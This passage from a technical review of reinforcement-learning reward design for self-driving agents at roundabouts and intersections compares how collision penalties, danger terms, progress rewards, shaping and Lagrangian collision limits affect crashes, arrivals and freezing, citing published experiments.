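| *Intelligent Roundabout Insertion*, most aggressive | 1 | −0.2 | −1 | Any |
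| *Microscopic Traffic Simulation* | 1 | −1 | −1 | Any short of certainty |
| *Learning When to Drive in Intersections* | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| *Learning Negotiating Behavior* | 1, falling to 0 | −2 | −0.1 | 37%, falling to 5% |

Three of these rewards have a collision penalty of 1, but their limits are 25%, 50% and almost 100%. An experiment on collision penalties therefore has to keep the time-out value fixed, and readers need to know that value before comparing that experiment's freezing rate with another's.

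### Experiments that vary the penalty

No published experiment appears to vary only the collision penalty at a roundabout and report arrivals, collisions and time-outs at each value. Cao and Yun used a single reward for each junction. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023) also used one reward when they compared three algorithms in *Safe, Efficient, Comfort, and Energy-saving Automated Driving through Roundabout*.

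Their reward would be a good candidate for such a test because a car standing still in the centre of its lane, with no vehicle on a collision course, collects about 0.75 per step, while a moving car can collect at most 1. All three of their algorithms still learned to drive through the roundabout, which earned a further reward of 1 on arrival.

The closest experiment is in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which trained a DQN agent to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights while another car and a pedestrian might cross its path. The agent received +1 for completing the turn. The experimenters tried collision penalties from 1 to 5 and penalties of up to 0.05 for each action. With a collision penalty of 5, the car stayed at its starting position. The safest usable policy came from a collision penalty of 1.5. Any safer policy was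 slower on average than an agent choosing at random from a list of safe actions.

This refusal was almost certainly a failure of learning, because much better policies existed. In the version with both a car and a pedestrian, the published DQN driver crashed in 0.96% of 10,000 test runs. At a penalty of 5, a driver with that crash rate would average a reward of about 0.94 per run before deductions for time, compared with zero or less for standing still. The experimenters also trained an agent that could choose only actions calculated to give it a more than 99.99% chance of completing the turn safely. It finished in about 28 steps on average and never crashed in 10,000 runs.

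The experiment is direct evidence that raising C can lead to a refusal that the reward doesn't justify. It doesn't show at what penalty the refusal begins, because the paper reports no success or time-out rates for penalties between 1.5 and 5. The penalty for each action also varied. The paper doesn't report whether the experimenters trained more than one agent at each setting. If a single unlucky run produced the refusal, another run at the same penalty might have learned to drive.

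A planner can help separate the effect of the reward from the effect of learning. *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses a planner that simulates possible futures before each decision and picks the action with the best expected return. It doesn't learn from its crashes, so bad early experience can't make it less likely to enter.

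The test varied the penalty for each action instead of the collision penalty. Raising it made the car cross sooner but collide more often. With a cautious setting, the planner completed 99.0% of 1,000 left turns and collided in 0.2%, so the remaining 0.8% were time-outs. Repeating the test with different collision penalties would show how much refusal comes from the reward rather than from errors in the planner's traffic model or the limits of its search.

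Outside driving, *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) varies the collision penalty for simulated pedestrians. Bumping into one another slows them down even without a penalty. They reached their destinations reliably with a penalty of around 0.05 and did worse with much larger or smaller ones. The comparison covers only arrivals and energy use, so it doesn't show whether the pedestrians that failed under large penalties stood still.

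A larger penalty does not always produce more caution. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* raised a robot arm's collision penalty from 0.2 to 5, but the arm kept no further from the pillars and avoided them no more often. With thicker pillars, 1 of 10 agents trained with the larger penalty succeeded safely in at least half its attempts, compared with 1 of 30 trained with the original penalty. The arm could pass through a pillar and carry on, so a collision interfered less with its task than a crash at a junction would.

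### One driver, many penalties

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* trains a single driver under many penalties, which could let the missing roundabout experiment be run with much less computation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used this approach earlier, randomising each car's reward weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to its lane and obeying traffic rules. Some of their cars are cautious, others tend to run traffic lights, and a few will drive against traffic.

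A tester could change only the collision weight, repeat the same roundabout episodes and count the three outcomes. The benchmark tests described by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare their driver with other systems, not one collision weight with another.

Such a test would measure how the penalty affects a trained agent. To find out whether a high penalty stops an untrained agent from learning, the tester would have to train separate agents, each with a different fixed penalty, and repeat the training several times.

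Feeding reward weights to the network can also make it drive worse. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, a driver that received its reward weights as input scored 94.70%. The paper's own method scored 99.29% and was the only driver with extra inputs of this kind to beat an ordinary self-play driver. A poor result at one collision weight might therefore reflect the difficulty of learning many driving styles at once.

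*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out that a designer who randomises the weights has to choose a range for each weight instead of a single value. The designer also still has to decide which penalties to include. In a separate test, drivers trained for 100 billion steps with fixed rewards had few at-fault collisions among copies of themselves but did worse among cars that followed a standard rule-based model, whether the reward was simple or more detailed. A penalty that works well among copies of the same driver may therefore do much worse in other traffic.

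*CounterPlay* (2026) describes a driver that still had problems with yielding and time-outs after 100 billion steps of self-play, and more of the same training helped little. The paper's method returns to an earlier moment in a failed episode, tries a different driving style from there, and trains the driver on the styles that worked. After a billion more steps, the driver scored 7.9 points higher on a set of interactive scenes than one that had continued with ordinary training.

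The score also reflects collisions and cars leaving the road, so it is unclear how many time-outs the method prevented. But the comparison used moderate reward settings, and changing the driving style was enough to complete some scenes in which the original driver had run out of time. Excessive yielding can therefore persist through very long training even without an extreme collision penalty.

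## Experiments with other forms of collision reward

Instead of raising the collision penalty, a designer who wants fewer crashes can penalise danger before contact, penalise slow crashes less than fast ones, or base the reward mainly on progress along the route. The designer can also have a crash end the episode with little or no negative reward. Each of these changes what a car earns by entering a junction or by waiting, so each can make the car refuse to enter as well as prevent refusal.

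### Penalising danger before contact

With a fixed collision penalty, an agent gets feedback about danger only when it crashes. A penalty for danger adds feedback from near misses, which are more common than crashes. Designers usually base this penalty on the distance to other vehicles or the time to collision. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues favour time to collision, because a very short time requires an immediate response, while a short distance may be harmless.

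At a give-way line, traffic may pass two metres in front of a stationary car without being on a collision course with it. A penalty based on distance would apply while the car waits there, giving it a reason to enter the junction or stop further back. A penalty based on time to collision at current speeds would be zero.

The motorway reward from Makantasis and colleagues includes a penalty based on distance, but only to vehicles in the car's own lane. For a vehicle δ metres away and a minimum safe distance of δ₀, the penalty is e^(−(δ − δ₀)). It is 0.007 five metres beyond the safe distance and 0.37 one metre beyond it. At the safe distance, the penalty reaches 1, and the reward function counts this as a collision and subtracts another 20, even if the car has not touched anything.

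Danger penalties also reduce the reward for successful crossings. If an attempt to cross collects an average danger penalty of D, entering pays only if

p < (G + W − D)/(G + C).

When the goal reward G and the collision penalty C are both 1 and there is no penalty for waiting, the highest acceptable collision risk p is 50% if the expected near-miss penalty D is 0, and 25% if D is 0.5. Once D exceeds 1, refusing is better even for a car that never crashes. But a car that learns from near misses may choose safer gaps, which lowers both p and D. Whether refusals increase therefore depends on whether the agent learns to cross more safely or only to stay out.

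### A risk term at CARLA intersections

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, start from the blocked-road problem, in which a car may earn more reward by driving into an obstacle than by waiting. They argue that changing the reward weights may reduce the problem but won't fully solve it, because the agent still gets no feedback on the risky actions that precede a crash.

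Abouelazm and colleagues rank the driving objectives in their reward by priority. The episode ends when the car crashes, leaves the road or reaches the goal, and only the reward for that outcome counts in the final step. At every other step, the car loses 1 for breaking a traffic rule and gains up to 1 for progress. Driving style (speed and lane position) has a weight of 0.25, and comfort 0.0625. Earlier work on ordered driving rules often put progress last, which they warn may teach an agent to stand still permanently.

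The risk term has the same priority as progress and subtracts up to 1 per step. Half of it depends on distance and half on speeds and accelerations, with safe distances adapted from a set of formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For vehicles on crossing paths, the second half uses time to collision, calculated as if both vehicles were accelerating towards each other as hard as possible. This penalty begins when the time to collision falls to seven seconds and reaches its maximum at 0.7 seconds. At two seconds it subtracts about 0.27, while driving at the desired 4 m/s earns 0.67 for progress, so moderate danger does not cancel the incentive to move.

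The collision penalty rises with speed, from 25 for a stationary car to 50 at the maximum of 6 m/s. The agent earns 50 for arriving close to the middle of its lane and 25 for arriving elsewhere, and loses 50 for leaving the road. An agent early in training that creeps into the junction therefore risks a smaller penalty than one that enters fast, but it also stays in the path of traffic for longer.

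Running out of time carries no penalty, because a car at a junction may have good reason to wait. However, the driving-style term subtracts 0.125 per step from a stationary car's reward, so after 200 steps the car has lost 25, as much as it would in the slowest possible crash. The blocked-road problem can therefore return in a long enough episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, these deductions would total at most 12.5, and waiting would remain the better choice unless the risk term also penalised the car for standing near the obstacle.

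Abouelazm and colleagues tested the reward at CARLA intersections without traffic lights. The agent used a camera and a laser scanner and was trained with DQN. It chose a target speed and a position in the lane, and a separate planner planned the path. The researchers trained it on seven intersections and tested it on three others. They compared three versions of the reward: one with only traffic rules and progress, one that added style and comfort, and one that also added the risk term. They defined traffic density as the share of the maximum permitted number of vehicles and obstacles.

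| Density | Reward | Arrived | Crashed | Left the road | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rules and progress | 34.2% | 42.5% | 23.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | With style and comfort | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | With risk term as well | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | Rules and progress | 26.6% | 55.6% | 17.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | With style and comfort | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
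| 0.75 | With risk term as well | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 | Rules and progress | 21.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | With style and comfort | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.0 | With risk term as well | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% | 0.0% |

At every density, the risk term reduced crashes and increased arrivals, so the car did not become safer by refusing to enter. But it left the road more often. At density 0.5, crashes fell by 15.9 percentage points and off-road exits rose by 7.1, which offset nearly half of the improvement. In the densest traffic, the rise offset slightly more than half. Abouelazm and colleagues regard this as a necessary trade-off. The car may have left the road because it swerved to reduce the risk penalty, which shrinks as the sideways distance to another vehicle grows.

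The experiment can't show whether a risk term stops cars from freezing, because hardly any cars froze without it. It also can't show whether the risk term would still work with a much larger C, because all three versions used the same collision penalty.

They do suggest that rewarding progress at every step can keep even a very poor driver moving. In the densest traffic, the driver trained only on rules and progress lost an average of at least 13 points per episode from arrivals, crashes and off-road exits combined. A stationary car would have lost nothing under that version of the reward, but the driver timed out in only 0.2% of episodes. The progress reward probably made up for the lost points. This calculation is only a guide, because the paper's reported average returns are hard to reconcile with its reward weights.

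### Rescaling and the bonus for survival

The rescaling that highway-env uses to rule out negative rewards also makes standing still more attractive, and the effect grows with the collision penalty.

In the default roundabout, the highway-env code rescales rewards so that −1 (a collision) becomes 0 and 0.2 (a step at top speed) becomes 1. A stationary car's original reward of 0 becomes 1/1.2 = 0.83. If a designer changes the collision reward to −10, the stationary car's reward becomes 10/10.2 = 0.98, only 0.02 less per step than the reward for driving at top speed.

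The rescaling adds C to the reward at every step, then divides all rewards by the same number. The division doesn't affect the best policy, but the addition causes a problem because it increases the loss from a crash. A car that survives all 11 steps receives the extra C 11 times, while one that crashes on the third step receives it only three times. The crashed car therefore misses eight of these bonuses in addition to receiving the original penalty of C, for a total loss of 9C.

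The next table shows the highest crash risk at which driving at top speed beats standing still, if any crash happens on the third step and rewards are not discounted.

| C | Slow step after rescaling | Highest risk, original reward | Highest risk, rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 85% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 19% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 0.998 | 2.2% | 0.24% |

At C = 10, rescaling lowers the acceptable risk almost as much as another tenfold increase in the penalty would. Anyone measuring the effect of C in this simulator should therefore switch off the rescaling, which the code allows, or account for the extra bonus.

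Adding a positive constant to every step can also discourage the car from arriving. Suppose a car receives 0.1 per step, an episode lasts at most 100 steps, and reaching the exit after 20 steps ends the episode with a reward of G. Arriving then earns G + 2 in total, while waiting at the line earns 10. Unless G is greater than 8, refusing to enter is the best policy even if crossing is perfectly safe. The default roundabout avoids this problem because arriving does not end the episode.

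A designer can avoid negative rewards without rewarding a car for standing still. If standing still earns zero and only progress earns more, the car can't improve its return by crashing early or collect reward by waiting.

### Rewarding route completion

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, built a reward of this kind. At each step, the car earns the percentage of the route it has just completed, up to a total of 100:

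reward = (route completed in this step) × (product of penalty factors) − T.

The penalty factors lie between 0 and 1 and reduce what the car earns by moving. Driving on the wrong side of the road sets the factor to 0. Speeding lowers it gradually, to 0 at 8 km/h over the limit. If a forecast for the next second predicts a collision, the car earns only half the normal reward for the following 500 simulator steps, or 50 seconds.

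Six events end the episode: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, taking a wrong turn, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. T is 1 for collisions and running red lights, and 0 for the other four. A crash therefore penalizes the car mainly by preventing further progress. This is similar to how GPUDrive removes crashed cars, but with a small penalty added.

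Jaeger and colleagues specify that T must be small enough not to penalise an agent early in training for starting to drive. Their training routes were 1 km long, so a T of 1 equals the reward for ten metres. An agent that drives more than ten metres before crashing therefore earns more reward than one that never moves, if it follows the other rules.

Discounting makes the penalty larger relative to the reward for future progress. The trained car averaged 16.4 km/h in tests. Jaeger and colleagues used ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, so at that speed on a 1 km route, all future progress is worth about 4.6 points. If a car at a junction can expect that much reward after crossing, entering is better than standing still at any collision risk below 82%. With a T of 100, the limit would be 4.4%.

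The discount factor also discourages waiting, because a five-second delay reduces the value of future progress by about 40%. Under the same assumptions, a car maximizing this reward would accept a collision risk of up to 32% rather than wait five seconds for a safe gap. The reward discourages the car from refusing to enter the junction, but it doesn't reflect a realistic tolerance for risk. It would also fail the first test that Knox and colleagues applied in their audit, because a car that crashes halfway receives 49 and a parked car receives nothing.

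### What the CaRL experiments found

Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with the one used for Roach, an earlier CARLA driver. Roach's reward adds up separate terms for matching a desired speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules calculate. Both agents learned by PPO. The comparison also varied the mini-batch size, the number of steps of experience averaged over for each update. The results below are driving scores, each averaged over five separately trained agents. A driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction.

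| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, the Roach agents got stuck in a policy of not driving on many routes. A stationary car earned good rewards for position and heading, and lost reward only for speed. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches make updates less noisy, so the agent is less likely to escape a poor policy by chance. A stationary car earns nothing under the route-completion reward, and with that reward the larger mini-batch helped.

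The agents may have been learning slowly rather than permanently stuck. With the larger mini-batches, each round of training used four times as much experience, so if the total amount of experience was the same, the agents received only a quarter as many updates. By the end of training, the Roach agents had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer.

Roach agents also refused to cross junctions for a reason unrelated to crashes. At a red light, the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full reward for speed. Some agents learned to wait through green lights for the next red. Lowering the collision penalty would not remove the reward for waiting. With more training, many agents stopped waiting through green lights but still slowed down at them, in one example from 4 to 3 m/s.

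Increasing training from 10 million to 300 million steps, with a mini-batch of 16,384, raised the route-completion driver's driving score from 31 to 64. The final driver had about 85% fewer collisions with vehicles than Roach, but Roach had only 10 million steps of training, so the difference isn't due to the reward alone. A hand-written driver with extra information about the test scenarios scored 73.

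The final driver completed 82% of its routes on average. Its most common failures were missing motorway exits and being hit from behind by cars that ran red lights, so the remaining 18% does not measure how often it refused to enter a junction. In an earlier test, giving the network a wider view and less route guidance cut its completion from 94% to 63%, largely because it took more wrong turns. The change also reduced its vehicle collisions by about a third.

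The experiments show that an agent can learn to avoid crashes with a very small explicit penalty. None of them varied T or removed individual penalty factors, so they don't show how large T can become before the agent stops driving.

### When a stationary car still earns reward

Jaeger and colleagues also adapted their reward to nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, where every run lasts 15 seconds. A car that finishes its route early gets no further reward for progress, and they found that agents drove aggressively and did too little to avoid collisions. They therefore reserved 60 of the 100 available points for survival, spread evenly over the run.

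A stationary car then earns 60, a perfect drive 100, and an immediate crash −0.4. Without discounting, driving is better than standing still if the risk of an immediate crash is below 40%. Without the survival bonus, the limit would be 99%. The agents still learned to drive, and scored 99.4 out of 100 on nuPlan's progress test. The simulator may have helped, since cars start at the speed of the recorded human driver and other cars may run into one that stops.

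Another version of the reward copied nuPlan's scoring system by adding points for speed-limit compliance, comfort and time to collision. The weights for these three terms and progress were 4:2:5:5, respectively. A stationary car satisfies everything except progress, so it can collect 11/16, or about 69%, of the total. This version improved the nuPlan score by about 2.6 points but made performance worse in preliminary CARLA runs, which Jaeger and colleagues attribute to agents getting stuck at not driving.

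Jaeger and colleagues also offer an explanation for the results of *Imitation Is Not Enough*, in which reinforcement learning alone made less progress than the versions with human examples. The reward in that paper penalised collisions and leaving the road but gave nothing for progress, so standing still would be optimal in traffic that reacts to the car. They argue that the car learned to drive only because it also imitated humans and because the recorded traffic would crash into it if it stopped.

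### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A designer may want to encourage progress without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of shaping makes this possible. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. When the car moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

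F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The car gains reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and gives it back when the potential falls. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the undiscounted case in terms of loops: the extra rewards around any loop add up to zero, so an agent can't profit from going in circles.

Suppose a car needs four successful moves to cross a roundabout, with G = 1 and no discounting. The potential is 0 at the give-way line, rises to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 after the first three moves, and returns to 0 when the episode ends, whatever the outcome.

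| Event | Original reward | Reward with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting at the line | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the first three moves | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fourth move, reaching the exit | 1 | 0.25 |
| Crash after two moves | −C | −C − 0.5 |

A successful crossing still earns 1 in total, and waiting still earns nothing. A car that crashes after two moves loses the 0.5 it has gained, so its total is still −C. With discounting, the extra rewards over an episode add up to −Φ of the starting state under every policy.

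A potential-based reward is sure to leave the best policy unchanged only if the potential is zero at the end of the episode. If the car kept its 0.5 after a crash, the extra reward would be an ordinary progress reward and could change the best policy. The route-completion reward in *CaRL* works this way, since a car that crashes halfway keeps the points for the first half. Ng and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about the task, any extra reward not based on a potential may make a worse policy look best.

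Potential-based shaping can help an agent that hasn't yet discovered how to cross. In the example, a DQN driver gets a positive reward for its first successful move, before it has ever reached the exit. Shaping doesn't help if the algorithm evaluates each action only by the episode's total return, because the extra rewards cancel out.

Shaping also doesn't change the true difference in value between entering and waiting at the agent's current skill level. For the beginner in the earlier two-action example, entering is still worth 0.4 less than waiting. The extra rewards may help it learn the individual moves faster, but a beginner that estimates these values correctly still has a reason to stop trying to enter.

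If refusal is the best policy under the original reward, it remains the best after potential-based shaping. This holds even when the potential seems to penalise waiting. With Φ = 0.5 at the give-way line and a discount factor of 0.99, the car loses 0.005 for every step it waits. If it waits forever, the discounted losses add up to 0.5, but a car that enters at once also loses 0.5 overall.

Knox and colleagues propose a temporary bonus that cancels part of the collision penalty for a beginner. The bonus raises the return from crashing and leaves the return from waiting unchanged, so it can make entering the junction worthwhile at the agent's current skill. Because it changes these relative returns and is not potential-based, it can also change the best policy while it lasts.

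A designer could also base the potential Φ on danger, making it more negative as the time to collision gets shorter. The car would lose reward as it got into danger and regain it on getting out. Unlike the per-step penalty that Abouelazm and colleagues tested, this would give early feedback on near misses without lowering the total reward for a successful crossing. Neither they nor Jaeger and colleagues tested this kind of shaping, so its effect on refusal at junctions is unknown.

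## Limits on collisions in place of a fixed penalty

Someone has to choose the size of a fixed collision penalty, and it must be very large to keep crashes rare. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) explains why this makes learning difficult, using the example of a car learning to overtake. A trip without an accident earns between −1 and 1, and an accident earns −r. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the average return by pr. When pr is very small, the car can gain more from extra overtaking than it loses from extra accidents, so r has to be much larger than 1/p. To hold accidents to one in a billion trips, the penalty would have to be far above a billion.

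Such a penalty makes the return vary enormously from one episode to the next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the variance is at least

pr² − (pr + 1 − p)².

Accidents alone contribute pr² to the average squared return, and the average return is at most pr + 1 − p in absolute value. The variance is therefore at least pr² − (pr + 1 − p)², which is close to pr² if p is small and r is at least 1/p.

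With a crash probability of 0.001 and a penalty of 1,000, crashes lower the return by an average of 1 per episode, with a standard deviation of about 32. An agent would need about 100,000 episodes to estimate its average return with a standard error of 0.1, and only about 100 of them would contain a crash.

Learning from advantages instead of raw returns hardly reduces this noise. If the predicted return is −1, a crash with a return of −1000 still has an advantage of −999. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the prediction is hard to estimate from such noisy returns. They conclude that rules outside the learned part of the system should guarantee safety. Other researchers leave safety to the learning algorithm but replace the fixed penalty with a limit on collisions.

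### From a penalty to a limit

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses a collision limit, d, and the agent solves this problem:

maximise the average return, with average collisions per episode at or below d.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommend limits over fixed penalties because a designer may know the acceptable collision rate but can't work out before training which penalty would produce it. They also argue that, beyond some point, further safety improvements usually have no practical value. A limit can reflect this, but a fixed penalty keeps rewarding every reduction in collisions.

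The most common way to solve the problem, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), is the Lagrangian method. It trains the agent to maximise

return − λ × (collisions − d),

where λ, the multiplier, is a number that changes during training. For the agent, λ works exactly like a collision penalty C, because λd is the same whatever the agent does. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

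new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + α × (measured collision rate − d).

The step size α sets how fast λ changes. If the agent collides more often than the limit allows, λ rises, and if it collides less often, λ falls.

With a limit on collisions, the designer doesn't have to guess the penalty C, but the returns can still be noisy. If λ reaches 1,000 while the agent crashes in one episode out of 1,000, the returns are as noisy as they are with a fixed penalty of 1,000. The collision rate is also hard to measure. At that rate, even 100,000 episodes give an estimate with a standard error of about a tenth of the true rate.

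### How a limit can produce refusal

Suppose G = 1, waiting is not penalized, and the agent crashes in 15% of its attempts to enter a junction. Collisions are limited to 1% of episodes, the step size is 1, and λ starts at zero. The agent enters whenever entering has a higher expected return than refusing, and otherwise stays out.

At first the agent enters every time. Its collision rate is 14 percentage points above the limit, so each update adds 0.14 to λ. Entering is no longer worthwhile once λ exceeds 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. After 41 updates λ is 5.74, and the agent refuses to enter.

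The collision rate is then zero, only one percentage point below the limit, so λ falls by 0.01 per update. After eight updates it drops below 5.67 and the agent enters again. That update raises λ by 0.14, which takes 14 updates without entering to reverse. From then on, the agent enters in one update out of 15. Its average collision rate is 15%/15 = 1%, exactly the limit, and it arrives in only 5.7% of episodes.

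The algorithm has done what the designer asked. If the crash risk can't change, entering one time in 15 is the best policy that respects the limit. In general, under a limit d, an agent with crash risk p can enter in at most a fraction d/p of episodes, or in all of them if p is no larger than d.

| Crash risk per entry | Largest share of episodes with an entry | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
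| 5% | 20% | 19% |
| 2% | 50% | 49% |
| 1% | 100% | 99% |

A real agent can improve with practice, and starting λ at zero gives it some time to do so. With 100 episodes per update, the agent in the example makes 4,100 attempts before it first refuses. A step size of 0.1 would give it about ten times as many. But a beginner that crashes in 80% of its attempts has much less time, because refusing becomes its better choice once λ exceeds 0.25. With a step size of 1, the first update raises λ to 0.79.

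λ rises further above the threshold when the agent reacts slowly. If the 15% agent keeps entering for 30 updates after λ has passed the threshold of 5.67, λ reaches 9.94. It then takes 428 updates without a collision to fall back below 5.67. An agent that has stopped entering completely gets no practice at entering during those updates.

### Limits per entry, per kilometre and on completion

A limit per episode lets an agent offset dangerous entries with episodes in which it doesn't drive. A limit per entry prevents this. The designer can write it as

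average collisions − d × average entries ≤ 0,

so that each entry adds d to the number of collisions allowed and an episode of waiting adds nothing. An agent that can't get below a 15% crash risk then has only one way to meet a 1% limit, which is never to enter. An agent that can choose its gaps has to choose ones with an average risk of 1% or less. The per-entry limit therefore controls how dangerous the entries are but doesn't require any.

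With a limit on collisions per kilometre, a car can't increase the number of collisions it is allowed by staying parked. However, it can do so by driving many easy kilometres on quiet roads, and then enter junctions when it is risky. It can also avoid junctions altogether. This limit suits a whole journey better than a single junction.

To rule out refusal, the designer can also require a minimum completion rate. Suppose the agent must arrive in at least 80% of episodes and collide in at most 1%. It can meet both limits only if its crash risk when it enters the junction is about 1.2% or lower. A second multiplier, μ, rises when arrivals fall short and adds to the goal reward, so a refusing agent soon has a reason to enter again.

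For the agent with a 15% crash risk, no policy meets both requirements. If both step sizes are 1, one update without entering raises μ by 0.8, and entering is again the better choice until λ passes 10.2 or μ shrinks. The agent ends up entering in about 11 updates out of 12, and both multipliers keep growing. The designer can see from this that the agent isn't yet good enough for the task. The agent also keeps practising, but its collision rate during training is far above the limit.

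### Safety Gym

In November 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated robot tasks for constrained learning. The announcement gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. The tasks don't involve road traffic. A robot moves to a goal, presses a button or pushes a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile objects and moving obstacles.

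Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on 18 tasks, with three training runs for each. Every episode lasted 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact or in a dangerous area added 1 to the cost. The limit was 25 per episode, so the robot could be unsafe in up to 2.5% of its steps. They added the Lagrangian method to PPO and to TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), an earlier method that also restricts how far each update can change the policy. They also tested CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which calculates the penalty from scratch at each update. The results below are relative to ordinary PPO, and the excess cost is the amount above the limit.

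| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian limit | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian limit | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but lost most of the return. PPO with a limit kept 35% of ordinary PPO's return in the easier tasks and 13% in the tasks with more hazards. Some loss is unavoidable, because ordinary PPO earned part of its return by taking unsafe routes.

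The result for a four-legged robot looks more like a failure to learn. Ordinary PPO taught it to walk and complete tasks. With the limit, PPO earned 0% of that return and TRPO about 5%, so on average the robot made almost no progress on its tasks. The scores don't show whether it stood still or moved without getting anywhere. It had to learn to walk and avoid hazards at once, much as a driving agent new to roundabouts has to learn to drive while its crashes raise the penalty.

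Ray and colleagues also propose ranking every agent that meets the limit above every agent that breaks it. If the limit were crashes in 1% of episodes, a car that never enters a roundabout would rank above the learned driver in *Intelligent Roundabout Insertion using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which arrived in 98.9% of episodes and crashed in 1.1%. A ranking for junctions therefore also needs a minimum completion rate.

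Researchers still use tasks from the benchmark. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) includes two button tasks and one box-pushing task in its experiments.

### Recording collisions separately

A designer who sets a limit on collisions needs a count of them that is separate from the reward. MetaDrive returns both a reward and a cost at every step. By default, the cost is 1 if the car hits a vehicle, a person or an object, or leaves the road, and 0 otherwise.

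The default reward also includes a penalty of 5 for hitting a vehicle or an object. If a designer keeps that penalty and adds a Lagrangian limit, the total penalty for the collision is 5 + λ. This total can be too large even when λ is zero, and the algorithm cannot lower it further. The limit alone controls caution only if the designer sets the fixed penalty to zero.

Under the default settings, a car that stands still until the step limit gets zero reward and zero cost, so it meets any collision limit. A designer therefore has to report arrivals, which the simulator also records, alongside the cost.

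*MetaDrive* (2021), the paper that introduced the simulator, used this cost to compare learning methods on roads with scattered obstacles. A crash did not end the episode, and the limit was a total cost of 1. Because the cost applies at each step of contact, a car that scraped along an obstacle for five steps would reach five times the limit. For one method, the researchers adjusted λ with a controller that also responds to past violations and to how fast the cost is changing, which reduces swings in λ. That method had lower total costs than a version with a fixed penalty and performed almost as well.

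In *SafeDreamer* (2023), an agent learned a model of the simulator and used it to plan under a cost limit. It reached its destination in all 10 test drives on a MetaDrive road, with an average cost of 2.2. A PPO agent with a fixed penalty reached its destination in 72% of its drives, with an average cost of 14.1. So a cost limit doesn't have to stop an agent from driving, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the limit from that of the learned model. Training and testing also used the same road.

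### Experiments at intersections

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), reports arrivals, collisions and freezing at an intersection without traffic lights. The car had 25 seconds to turn left, go straight or turn right. They trained each method five times for 10,000 episodes and tested it on 500 episodes per manoeuvre. They count leaving the road as a collision and calculate freezing as Cao and Yun do.

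All the drivers in the table below used soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning method that rewards randomness in the policy. The limit applied to a cost for predicted collisions. One version also checked each action before the car carried it out. If the predicted cost was too high, the program adjusted the action in small steps until the cost was acceptable or it had taken 50 steps. The figures are averages over the three manoeuvres.

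| Driver | Arrived | Crashed | Froze |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 83.3% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| SAC with penalty for getting too close | 84.9% | 13.7% | 1.4% |
| SAC with Lagrangian limit | 85.7% | 12.6% | 1.7% |
| SAC with limit and action correction | 90.7% | 7.6% | 1.7% |
| SAC with attention network | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| SAC with limit, correction and attention | 97.9% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

The Lagrangian limit alone did little better than the penalty for getting too close, and the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. Adding action correction cut crashes much more. In the left turn, the limit and correction together raised freezing from 0.4% to 2.6% for the ordinary network and from 0% to 1.4% for the attention network. But arrivals also rose, from 79.2% to 84.2% and from 95.2% to 95.8%, because crashes fell by more than freezing increased.

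The attention network reduced crashes more than the limit and correction did, and it almost eliminated freezing. Cao and Yun's roundabout agent also froze far less with an attention network, so better perception seems to help under both a limit and a fixed penalty.

The reward in this experiment strongly encouraged the car to keep moving. It added 100 for arriving, subtracted 50 for a collision, and at each step subtracted an amount that grew with the square of the distance to the destination. Leng and colleagues note that several drivers went faster to avoid more of these deductions. The low rates of freezing therefore don't show what a limit on collisions would do if waiting brought no deductions.

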